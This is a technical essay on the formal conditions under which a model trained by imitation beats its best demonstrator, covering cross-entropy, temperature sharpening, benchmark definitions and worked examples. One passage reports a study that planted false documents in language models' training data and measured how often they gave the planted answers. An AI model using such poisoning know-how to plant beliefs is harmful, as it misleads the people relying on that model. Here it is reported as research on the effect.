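# When a model trained by imitation can beat its best demonstrator: the formal conditions

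## What counts as beating the best demonstrator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task by predicting what others did when they faced it. The others may be chess players, radiologists, people who write web pages, or computer programs. Most papers call them "experts", however weak they are, but "demonstrators" is more neutral and suits a subject where they are often wrong. The model, or imitator, sees no scores and gets no corrections. The usual aim is only to match the demonstrators, and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the main objective as replicating the expert's behaviour.

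Some imitators do better than anyone they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the games of online chess players rated below 1000. With one change to how it picked its moves, it played at a rating of about 1500. In a plain-language post of the same title, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare this to a novice playing in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players. Everyone in the audience shouts out a move, and the novice plays the move shouted loudest. Each of them blunders now and then, but most of them rarely blunder at the same moment, so the novice plays better than any of them. The analogy makes the result believable, but predicting when it will happen requires exact definitions.

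### Inputs, outputs and training

An input $x$ is whatever the demonstrator responds to, such as a chess position, a question, or the first half of a sentence. An output $y$ is the response, drawn from a finite set. Demonstrator $i$ is a probability distribution $f_i(y \mid x)$, which gives the chance of each output on each input. A demonstrator who always answers a question the same way puts probability 1 on that answer.

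Zhang and colleagues assume that all $k$ demonstrators face the same stream of inputs and that one of them, picked uniformly at random, answers each input. The training data then follow the mixture, the plain average of the demonstrators' distributions:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Real demonstrators choose what they write about. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the equal weight $1/k$ with $g(i \mid x)$, the probability that an input $x$ comes from demonstrator $i$. A lawyer then gets more weight on questions about law than on questions about fish.

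The imitator $f$ learns by minimising cross-entropy, which on a given input is

$$H(\bar f, f) = -\sum_y \bar f(y \mid x)\,\log f(y \mid x)$$

Cross-entropy gives the imitator a penalty for each output a demonstrator produces. The penalty depends only on the probability the imitator assigned to that output, and it is larger when that probability is lower. Suppose 70% of the demonstrators' answers to some question are "yes" and 30% are "no". An imitator that assigns 0.7 to "yes" has an average penalty of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), while a more confident one that assigns 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.76. The confident imitator does worse even if "yes" is the correct answer, because cross-entropy measures only agreement with the demonstrators.

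The truth comes in through the reward $r(x, y)$, a score for giving output $y$ to input $x$. It might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the chance of winning after a given chess move. Whoever evaluates the model supplies the reward afterwards, along with a distribution of test inputs $p_{\text{test}}$. The average reward of a demonstrator or an imitator is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

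### The definition

Zhang and colleagues say that the fitted imitator $\hat f$ achieves "transcendence" when

$$R(\hat f) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

A model beats its best demonstrator when its average reward on the test inputs is higher than every demonstrator's. Abreu and colleagues use the same definition in their wider set-up.

The best demonstrator is the one with the highest average score across all the test inputs, including those that demonstrator is bad at. Inconsistency also lowers a demonstrator's score, so the definition makes sense even with a single demonstrator. Someone who knows the right answer but slips one time in ten scores 0.9, while an imitator that never slips would score 1.

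The choice of test inputs alone can determine whether an imitator beats the best demonstrator. On a test of only legal questions, the best demonstrator is probably a lawyer who makes few errors, so an imitator has little room to do better. If the test also covers marine biology, the same lawyer is much easier to beat.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the learner has unlimited data and can fit any function. Abreu and colleagues drop the second assumption and restrict the learner to a class of functions, which matters when the data contains things the learner cannot copy.

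### Temperature

Fitting the imitator leaves open how to draw an output from it. Plain sampling draws each output with exactly the probability the imitator has learned. The common alternative is to sharpen those probabilities first, using a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$p_T(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

The formula raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then divides by the sum of the results so that they add up to 1. This never changes the ranking of the outputs by probability. $T = 1$ gives back the original distribution, and as $T$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most probable output (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*). For example, if an imitator has learned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three outputs, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 1/2$,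 and the first rises to 0.94 at $T = 1/4$.

The original proofs in Zhang and colleagues' paper use a different formula, which exponentiates the probabilities themselves, in proportion to $\exp(p/T)$. At $T = 1$ it turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, which is flatter than the distribution the imitator learned, so temperature 1 in that formula is not plain sampling. As $T$ goes to 0, both formulas put all the probability on the most probable output, so results about that limit hold for either.

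Because the reward depends on the sampling rule, any claim that an imitator beats its demonstrators is about a model at a particular temperature.

### Four benchmarks

The best single demonstrator is one of several possible benchmarks for a model trained by imitation. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, sets out four. In the paper's setup, each question has a correct numerical answer $a$, and demonstrator $i$ of $m$ answers $\hat a_i$. Performance is squared error averaged over questions, so lower is better.

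| Cunningham's label | The imitator's error must be no larger than | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the demonstrators' errors | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | the error of their averaged answer | $\mathbb{E}[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | the error of the best demonstrator | $\min_i \mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | the error of the best demonstrator on each question | $\mathbb{E}[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |

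The strong benchmark is Zhang and colleagues' definition in terms of error, except that Cunningham counts a tie as a success.

Parts of the ranking are fixed. The best demonstrator can't be worse than the average one, and picking the best demonstrator for each question can't be worse than using the same one throughout, and is often better. For example, in October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five systems. The best system solved nine, but every problem was solved by at least one system. If those five systems were the demonstrators, the strong benchmark would be nine and the super-strong benchmark would be ten.

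The averaged answer is the awkward one. On any question, writing $\bar a$ for the average of the demonstrators' answers,

$$(a-\bar a)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (a-\hat a_i)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar a)^2$$

The error of the average equals the average error minus the spread of the answers. The spread is never negative, so the medium benchmark is always at least as hard as the weak one. Against the best demonstrator, though, it can fall on either side. Let the correct answer be 10 and let there be two demonstrators:

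- They answer 7 and 13. Their average is 10, with an error of 0, while each of them alone has a squared error of 9. The averaged answer wins.
- They answer 11 and 17. Their average is 14, with a squared error of 16, while the better demonstrator has a squared error of 1. The averaged answer loses badly.

The spread between the demonstrators is 9 in both cases, but the order of the two benchmarks flips because the demonstrators' errors lie on opposite sides of the truth in the first case and on the same side in the second. This is why Cunningham says that nobody can rank the medium and strong benchmarks in general.

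When answers are numerical, simple averaging can be enough to pass even the super-strong benchmark. In the first case, the answers are 7 and 13, and the best demonstrator on the question has a squared error of 9, while the average has none. This conflicts with Cunningham's argument that cancelling noise and combining expertise can meet the first three benchmarks, but that the super-strong one would need more, such as better prior assumptions or the use of knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. The argument is safer when the answers are options on a list and each demonstrator is consistent, because a vote can only return an option that somebody chose.

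### Why "superhuman" needs a benchmark

People who call a system superhuman rarely say which of these opponents it beat, and the claim often holds against one but not another. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI ran a competition at MIT in which eight teams of mathematicians and strong students tackled 23 problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the leading AI system of the time solved 22% of the problems. The average team solved 19%, the best team solved 26%, and the teams' combined solutions covered 35%. So the system beat the average team (the weak benchmark), fell one problem short of the best team (the strong benchmark), and fell well short of all the teams combined (the super-strong benchmark).

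A single leaderboard sometimes mixes the weak and medium benchmarks. SuperGLUE is a collection of ten language-understanding tasks with a published human score for each. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that for most tasks the human score came from a majority vote among several annotators, which is close to Cunningham's medium benchmark. For a task about word meanings, it was the average of four people's scores, which is the weak benchmark. The best systems listed in the paper beat the majority vote on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 96.0% to 93.6%, but lost to the average on word meanings, 77.7% to 80%. The humans also answered only a sample of the test questions, about 3% of them in one task.

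Forecasting is a current example. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and cites ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasts. The human standard there is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems match that median. Because a median pools the group's forecasts, this is the medium benchmark again, or close to it.

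The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared bots with professionals both as teams and individually. Its team forecasts on yes-or-no questions are also medians, as Wilson and Bash of Metaculus explain. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Alexander's phrase therefore fits the pooled comparison fairly well but fits the individual one badly, at least on this set of questions.

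None of these systems is a pure imitator, and the humans they faced were mostly not the people whose work trained them. This is another way in which being "superhuman" differs from beating the best demonstrator. A model trained on amateurs can outscore all of them and still lose to a professional. A model can also beat a panel of tired, badly paid annotators but do worse than the people who wrote its training data.

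### A running example

A very small example illustrates most of what follows. Three demonstrators, A, B and C, answer yes-or-no questions of three kinds. The kinds are equally common in training and in the test, and the demonstrators answer all of them equally often. Each demonstrator is always wrong on one kind and always right on the other two. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

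| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Best on each question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three demonstrators are equally good, so the average and the best both score 2/3. Choosing the best demonstrator for each question would give a score of 1, because at least one of them knows the answer to each kind of question. A model beats the best demonstrator here if it scores more than 2/3, and it could score as high as 1.

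The room for an imitator to beat the best demonstrator depends on the test. If we remove the questions of kind 3 but keep the same training data and imitator, C answers every question correctly, so the best demonstrator scores 1 and no imitator can do better.

On every question, two of the three demonstrators give the right answer, so the mixture gives it probability 2/3. An imitator that has learned the mixture and uses plain sampling also scores 2/3. This ties with the best demonstrator, which counts as a success under Cunningham's strong benchmark but not under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Under equal weights, plain sampling can never do better than tie. The table omits the medium benchmark because the average of two "yes" answers and one "no" is neither "yes" nor "no", and its score depends on the rule that turns it into an answer.

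Judging a real case means checking, in order, what the fitted imitator reproduces, how its outputs are drawn, whether the demonstrators err in different places, which errors the learner cannot copy, and how high the ceiling is. The ceiling is the score of the best answer anyone could form from everything the demonstrators' answers reveal. Knowing these things makes a test score much easier to interpret.

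## What a perfect imitator reproduces, and when that is enough

With unlimited data and no limit on the functions it can fit, an imitator learns the exact mixture of the demonstrators' answers, including their errors. Plain sampling from this mixture can beat the best demonstrator if the demonstrators mostly answer the questions they are good at, but not if they all answer each question equally often.

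### Why training leads to the mixture

An unrestricted learner can choose its output distribution separately for each input, so it is enough to look at a single input and leave $x$ out of the notation. Compare an imitator $f$ with one that matches the mixture $\bar f$. The difference between their average penalties is

$$H(\bar f, f) - H(\bar f, \bar f) = -\sum_y \bar f(y)\,\ln\frac{f(y)}{\bar f(y)}$$

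The proof that this is never negative uses the fact that $\ln t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Putting $t = f(y)/\bar f(y)$ and summing over the outputs that the demonstrators sometimes produce gives

$$-\sum_y \bar f(y)\,\ln\frac{f(y)}{\bar f(y)} \;\ge\; -\sum_y \bigl(f(y) - \bar f(y)\bigr) = 1 - \sum_y f(y) \;\ge\; 0$$

Both inequalities are equalities only when $f$ equals $\bar f$ on every output, so the mixture is the unique minimizer. In the earlier example, where 70% of the answers are "yes", the lowest possible average penalty is 0.61, and the imitator that assigns 0.9 to "yes" has an average penalty 0.15 higher.

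The proof covers only inputs that occur in training. Other inputs do not contribute to the cross-entropy loss, so minimising it does not determine how the imitator behaves on them.

Real networks have limited capacity and data, but they can come close to this result. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems that appeared equally often with correct and incorrect solutions. The paper added up the probability the model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, then measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that copied the mixture exactly would score 50%.

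When all the errors came from one consistent false rule, the correct answer's share was 48.8% in a model with 86 million parameters and between 49.3% and 50.7% in models with 418 million to 3 billion. When the errors were random, it was 59.0% in the smallest model and about 55% to 57% in the larger ones. So the mixture result holds closely for consistent errors but is off by five to nine points for random errors, which the network cannot predict from the problem. One exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. It left the correct answer with 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this.

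Evidence from a much larger model is less direct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes calibration as a natural consequence of training on cross-entropy. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% probability are right. The paper reproduces OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (further training on rewards), which can pull a model away from the distribution it learned by imitation. But calibration is an average over many questions, so a model can be calibrated without matching the mixture on any particular one.

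### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best under fixed weights

Suppose that demonstrator $i$ supplies a fraction $w_i$ of the answers to every input, and that the imitator has learned the resulting mixture. Write $r_x(f)$ for the expected reward of $f$ on input $x$. Under plain sampling, the imitator's expected reward on that input is

$$r_x(\bar f) = \sum_y r(x,y) \sum_i w_i\, f_i(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, r_x(f_i)$$

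Drawing from the mixture is the same as picking a demonstrator at random with probability $w_i$ and then giving that person's answer. Averaging over the test inputs gives

$$R(\bar f) = \sum_i w_i\, R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. This is Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues, who prove it for equal weights. They add that transcendence might be possible if the demonstrators were not sampled uniformly, through a "bayesian weighting". The derivation shows that unequal weights are not enough, because any weights that stay the same on every input lead to the same inequality.

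An imitator ties with the best demonstrator only if every demonstrator who contributes is equally good. In the running example, A, B and C all score 2/3, so the imitator does too. If A supplies half of the answers and B and C a quarter each, the imitator scores 1/2 on the first kind of question and 3/4 on each of the other two, which still averages 2/3. But if three equally weighted demonstrators score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, an imitator that uses plain sampling scores 0.7, which is worse than the best demonstrator.

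The proposition also applies to a single demonstrator. An imitator of someone who slips one time in ten will slip one time in ten.

The proposition does not apply to a model that combines answers in some other way. In the earlier case, where two demonstrators answer 7 and 13 and their average is exactly right, plain sampling returns 7 or 13 but never the average. Cunningham's argument that an imitator gains by cancelling noise assumes a model that reports the average answer, so it doesn't conflict with the proposition.

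Abreu and colleagues tested something close to the proposition in a denoising experiment. They gave every synthetic demonstrator the same fraction of correct facts, with independent errors and no specialities. At temperature 1, the trained model's accuracy stayed close to that fraction.

### When demonstrators choose what to answer

In practice the weights vary with the input. If the demonstrators all contribute the same amount of data, and $p_i(x)$ is the frequency of input $x$ in demonstrator $i$'s part, then Bayes' rule gives demonstrator $i$'s share of the answers to $x$:

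$$g(i \mid x) = \frac{p_i(x)}{\sum_j p_j(x)}$$

The imitator's expected reward on $x$ is now $\sum_i g(i \mid x)\, r_x(f_i)$. On any single input this is still an average, so it cannot exceed the best demonstrator's score on that input. But different demonstrators can dominate on different inputs, and the imitator can then beat all of them overall through selection. Plain sampling can at most match the best demonstrator on each question, which is Cunningham's super-strong benchmark, and it does so only if the best demonstrators supply all the answers.

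Cunningham argues that language models benefit from selection because the people who write about a topic usually know about it. A model will answer questions about fish like an ichthyologist and questions about Ukraine like a Ukrainian. An image model could likewise outperform any single radiologist if paediatric radiologists labelled its training scans of children and veterinary radiologists labelled its training scans of animals.

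The input includes a question's wording as well as its topic. Cunningham quotes a blogger's observation that a more intelligent question to ChatGPT gets a more intelligent answer. If specialists write a larger share of the answers to questions in technical language, $g$ and the expected reward both differ between a technical and a plain phrasing of the same question.

### The condition for two demonstrators

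Let the demonstrators be $a$ and $b$, so that $g(a \mid x) + g(b \mid x) = 1$. Subtracting $a$'s reward from the imitator's on each input leaves only the part that comes from $b$:

$$R(\bar f) - R(f_a) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,g(b \mid x)\,(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))\,\bigr]$$

The same step for $b$ gives

$$R(\bar f) - R(f_b) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,g(a \mid x)\,(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,\bigr]$$

The averages are over the test inputs, while the shares come from the training data. To beat the best demonstrator, the imitator must beat both $a$ and $b$, which it does if and only if both right-hand sides are positive. This means that $b$ must be better than $a$ on average over the test inputs when each input is weighted by $b$'s share of the answers, and $a$ must be better than $b$ when each is weighted by $a$'s share.

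If both are positive, so is their sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\,\bigr] > 0$$

Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues requires that the demonstrator who answers an input more often tend to be the better one on that input. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a sum can be positive even when one of its parts is negative.

Suppose demonstrator $a$ is always right on the first half of the inputs and always wrong on the second half, and $b$ is the reverse. Each scores 0.5 overall. If each supplies 90% of the answers in the half it gets right, then the right answer has probability 0.9 on every input, so plain sampling scores 0.9. Both inequalities hold, each with a margin of 0.4.

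In this example, on every kind of input, a strong demonstrator $a$ is right 90% of the time and supplies 60% of the answers, while a weak demonstrator $b$ is right 50% of the time and supplies the other 40%. The theorem's expression is $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, which is positive, but the imitator scores $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$, well below $a$'s 0.9. The 0.08 is the sum of the imitator's margins over the two demonstrators, which are $0.24$ over $b$ and $-0.16$ over $a$.

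Abreu and colleagues describe their condition as a correlation between who writes more and who does better. In the second example there is no such correlation, since neither the shares nor the rewards vary. The expression is positive only because the better demonstrator writes more overall. Separating that effect gives a condition that is easier to use. If $a$ is the better demonstrator overall, then

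$$R(\bar f) - R(f_a) = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(g(a \mid x),\; r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\bigr) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x[g(b \mid x)]\,\bigl(R(f_a) - R(f_b)\bigr)$$

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, and it is large when $a$ answers most often where its advantage is greatest. The second term is the loss from mixing in a weaker demonstrator, and it equals $b$'s average share times $a$'s overall lead. The imitator beats both demonstrators exactly when the covariance is larger than this loss.

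The margin can be small even when the demonstrators specialise in a sensible way. Suppose a generalist and a specialist answer two equally common kinds of question:

| | First kind | Second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist's reward | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Specialist's reward | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Specialist's share of the answers | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Imitator's reward | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

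The covariance is 0.08 and the penalty is $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, so the imitator's average is 0.02 higher than the generalist's. If the specialist's share of the first kind rises from 10% to 20%, the imitator's average falls to 0.79, below the generalist's.

With more than two demonstrators, the imitator must satisfy one inequality for each, since it has to beat them all. We usually can't tell who wrote what in text from the web. If we treat "specialists" and "everyone else" as two demonstrators, the calculation still works, but each group's score is an average over its members, so an imitator that beats both groups may still lose to the best specialist.

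### A test on a fictional knowledge graph

Abreu and colleagues built a testbed in which they control what each demonstrator knows and how often each one writes about it. The testbed is built on a knowledge graph, a network of entities connected by facts. Each fact has a head, a relation and a tail, such as a person, "place of birth" and a town. They took the structure of a graph based on Wikidata, the public database, and had a language model replace the real names with invented ones. The resulting graph has about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts. Because the entities are fictional, a language model cannot have learned the facts beforehand.

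Each synthetic demonstrator has its own copy of the graph, in which some facts are false. The researchers make a fact false by replacing its head or tail with another entity of the same type, such as one country with another. A demonstrator's coverage is the fraction of facts that are correct in its copy. To produce a training paragraph, the program picks an entity from a demonstrator's copy and writes simple sentences about that entity's facts in random order.

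The imitator is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which the researchers train further on these paragraphs. They then give it the head and relation of each true fact and check whether it completes the sentence with the right tail.

In the selection experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each demonstrator a separate accuracy $s$ for each cluster. A demonstrator writes down a fact about the chosen entity with probability

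$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

At $\alpha = 0$, demonstrators write about all clusters equally often. At $\alpha = 1$, they write about each cluster in proportion to their accuracy on it, and never mention clusters they know nothing about. The experiment used coverages of 0.01 and 0.1, values of $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1, and a million paragraphs per run.

With enough demonstrators, the model reached near-perfect accuracy even when each demonstrator knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy also rose steadily with $\alpha$, which fits the idea that demonstrators need to write mostly about what they know.

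It does not isolate the theorem, however. The paper's default is greedy decoding (temperature 0), and the selection results name no other temperature. The theorem is about plain sampling. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each demonstrator is always right on a fraction $c$ of the clusters and always wrong on the rest. Those who know a fact always write it, and the others write a false version with probability $1-\alpha$. The true version's share of the statements is then

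$$\frac{c}{c + (1-c)(1-\alpha)}$$

which is also the accuracy of plain sampling:

| Coverage | $\alpha = 0.8$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.99$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 53% | 92% | 100% |

Plain sampling would beat every demonstrator in all of these cases, because 5% is more than 1%. But it would be nearly perfect only when $\alpha$ is very close to 1. When each demonstrator knows 1% of the facts, even a 1% chance of writing about each unknown fact makes about half of the statements false. Greedy decoding can do much better. With 1,000 demonstrators, a coverage of 0.01 and $\alpha = 0.8$, there would be about 10 true statements and 198 false ones for each fact, but the true answer is still the most common if the false statements name many different entities.

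Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for cases where non-experts share the same misconceptions, but their description of the experiment includes no step that gives several demonstrators the same false belief. If everyone who was wrong about a fact believed the same falsehood, greedy decoding would choose the truth only when more than half of the statements about that fact were true. In the rough calculation, that requires $\alpha$ above about 0.89 at a coverage of 0.1, and above about 0.99 at a coverage of 0.01. A cleaner test of the theorem would use plain sampling and vary $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Accuracy should start at the coverage, by Proposition 1, and rise from there.

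### When the wrong people write most

Selection fails mildly when people write about everything, including what they don't know. Cunningham illustrates this with a model in which the answer to a question is a weighted sum of its features, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$. Two people each see the true answers to a few questions and estimate the weights from them. If both then write down answers to every possible question, Cunningham conjectures that the computer learns the average of their estimates, which is exactly right for a least-squares fit.

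Suppose the true weights are 2, 4 and 6. One person has seen the answers to $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$, and in Cunningham's model estimates the weights as 4, 4 and 4. The other has seen the answers to $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$, and estimates 3, 3 and 6. The computer learns 3.5, 3.5 and 5. The first person correctly answers 4 to $(1,-1,1)$, but the computer answers 5. The second person correctly answers 0 to $(1,1,-1)$, but the computer answers 2. The computer gets both questions wrong because it averages the correct answer with a guess from the person who hadn't seen it.

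The failure is worse when the least informed demonstrators write the most. If the two specialists from the earlier example each supply 90% of the answers in the half they get wrong, the imitator scores 0.1, while each specialist scores 0.5. In the running example, each kind of question has one demonstrator who gets it wrong. If that demonstrator supplies 60% of the answers to it, the imitator's score drops from 2/3 to 0.4.

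Cunningham suggests that conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and partisan politics are like this. People who don't believe in astrology rarely write about the character of Virgos. In October 2023, GPT-4 answered a question about Virgos with a factual-sounding list of traits.

Experiments with controlled data show the same effect. When solutions from a consistent false rule made up 60% of Krestnikov's training data, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight language models on 1,000 false documents each. The models then gave the planted answer to direct questions between 95.8% and 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the planted choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training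 on true documents. The damage therefore depends on how the test uses the facts.

Ordinary imitation gives each demonstrator whatever weight the data happen to give them, but a researcher who knows who produced each demonstration can correct those weights. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) fits a model that estimates how skilled each demonstrator is in each situation while it learns what to do, without using any rewards. The model then relies less on people where they seem weak. On tasks that included robot control and chess, this method outperformed competing ones in 21 of 23 settings, improved the final reward by 7% on average, and could beat the best demonstrator.

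## How low-temperature sampling turns imitation into a vote

At temperature 0, an imitator that has learned the mixture of demonstrators' answers always gives the most common one. Lowering the temperature adds no information about which answers are right, so it helps only when the most common answer tends to be a good one.

### From the mixture to a vote

The mixture is already a count of votes. On an input $x$, demonstrator $i$ has a vote of size $g(i \mid x)$, their share of the answers, and divides it among the outputs in proportion to how often they give each one. Someone who always gives the same answer puts the whole vote on it, while someone who wavers between two answers splits it. Adding up the pieces gives

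$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_i g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

Under plain sampling, an output with 30% of the vote comes up 30% of the time. Lowering the temperature gradually favors the outputs with the most votes. At $T = 1/2$, the temperature formula squares every probability before rescaling. The square of an output's probability is the chance that two independent draws both produce it, so sampling at $T = 1/2$ is equivalent to drawing outputs in pairs until the two agree, then giving that output. At $T = 1/n$, all $n$ draws have to agree. If one output starts out twice as probable as another, it becomes four times as probable at $T = 1/2$ and 1,024 times as probable at $T = 1/10$. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the output with the most votes, or is split evenly if several tie.

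This limit, which Zhang and colleagues call a majority vote, is more accurately a plurality vote, because the answer with the most support wins even without a majority. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) describes plurality voting as the generalisation of majority voting to questions with more than two options. The winner can have far less than half the votes. In their denoising experiment, Abreu and colleagues trained a model on 100 synthetic demonstrators who each knew only 20% of the facts, so only about 20 of them held the true version of a typical fact. The other versions named randomly chosen entities, which usually left the true one with the most support, and at temperature 0 the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly.

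The name is also loose because demonstrators can split their votes, which means that the mode need not be anyone's favourite. In a toy example from their blog post, Zhang and colleagues imagine two demonstrators choosing among three actions, of which only the middle one is good. Each picks a bad action most of the time, but they lean in opposite directions. Suppose their probabilities are 0.55, 0.45 and 0 for one, and 0, 0.45 and 0.55 for the other. The average is 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275, so the good action wins although neither demonstrator prefers it. (The post puts "the majority of mass" on the good action, but that is impossible when each demonstrator picks it less than half the time.)

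Splitting can also hurt. Suppose A always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, while B and C each give the right one 70% of the time. If each voted for the answer they give most often, the right answer would win two to one. In the mixture, the wrong answer has probability $(1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 53\%$, so it wins under low-temperature sampling. This kind of vote gives more weight to consistent people, whether or not they are correct.

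### When low temperatures beat the best demonstrator

Let $\hat f_T$ be the imitator at temperature $T$, and let $\hat f_{\max}$ be the rule that always gives the mode, choosing at random if there is a tie. Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues states that

$$R(\hat f_{\max}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

if and only if there is some temperature $\tau$ between 0 and 1 such that $R(\hat f_T) > \max_i R(f_i)$ for every $T$ from 0 to $\tau$. In other words, all sufficiently low temperatures beat the best demonstrator exactly when the mode does.

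To prove it, suppose first that the mode beats the best demonstrator. On any single input, the imitator's probabilities approach those of $\hat f_{\max}$ as $T$ goes to 0. The expected reward on that input is a sum of finitely many terms, each a reward times a probability, so it approaches the mode's reward. As long as rewards are bounded, the average over the test inputs does the same:

$$\lim_{T \to 0} R(\hat f_T) = R(\hat f_{\max})$$

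This limit is strictly higher than the best demonstrator's score, so $R(\hat f_T)$ also exceeds that score once $T$ is small enough. The converse follows directly because the range of temperatures includes 0, where the imitator outputs the mode.

In the running example, the mixture gives the right answer probability 2/3 on every question. At $T = 1/2$ this becomes

$$\frac{(2/3)^2}{(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2} = \frac{4}{5}$$

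The score therefore rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 0.8 at temperature 0.5 and to 1 at temperature 0. Each demonstrator scores 2/3, so the model beats them all at any temperature below 1.

The proof doesn't depend on the weights in the mixture, so the proposition also covers demonstrators who specialise. This also simplifies the check, which is to run the model once at temperature 0 and compare its score with the best demonstrator's.

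If the model fails that check, a moderate temperature may still pass. Suppose a single demonstrator answers two equally common kinds of yes-or-no question and is right 70% of the time on one kind and 45% on the other. An imitator of this demonstrator would score as follows:

| Temperature | 70% kind | 45% kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| 1/2 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 1/4 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
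| 1/8 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The imitator beats the demonstrator at temperatures 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 but loses at 0. As the temperature falls, a right answer with a clear lead quickly becomes nearly certain, while a wrong answer with a narrow lead becomes nearly certain only at lower temperatures. Proposition 2 doesn't cover intermediate temperatures, so a test at temperature 0 alone can miss a success there.

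### How low the temperature must go

Suppose an input has $m$ possible outputs, and the two most probable have probabilities $p_1 > p_2$. Dividing the top and bottom of the temperature formula by $p_1^{1/T}$ leaves 1 in the numerator. Each of the other $m - 1$ outputs contributes at most $(p_2/p_1)^{1/T}$ to the denominator, so

$$p_T(\text{mode}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\,(p_2/p_1)^{1/T}}$$

It follows that the imitator gives the mode with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

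$$T \;\le\; \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln\bigl((m-1)(1-\delta)/\delta\bigr)}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, missing the mode with probability $\delta$ costs at most $\delta$ in average reward. To beat the best demonstrator, it is therefore enough to choose a $\delta$ smaller than the mode's lead over that demonstrator and a temperature that satisfies the inequality on every test input. A few closely contested inputs can violate it without much effect on the average.

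Zhang and colleagues' formula exponentiates the probabilities, so it depends on the difference $p_1 - p_2$ instead of the ratio $p_1/p_2$. Replacing $\ln(p_1/p_2)$ with $p_1 - p_2$ gives their version of the inequality.

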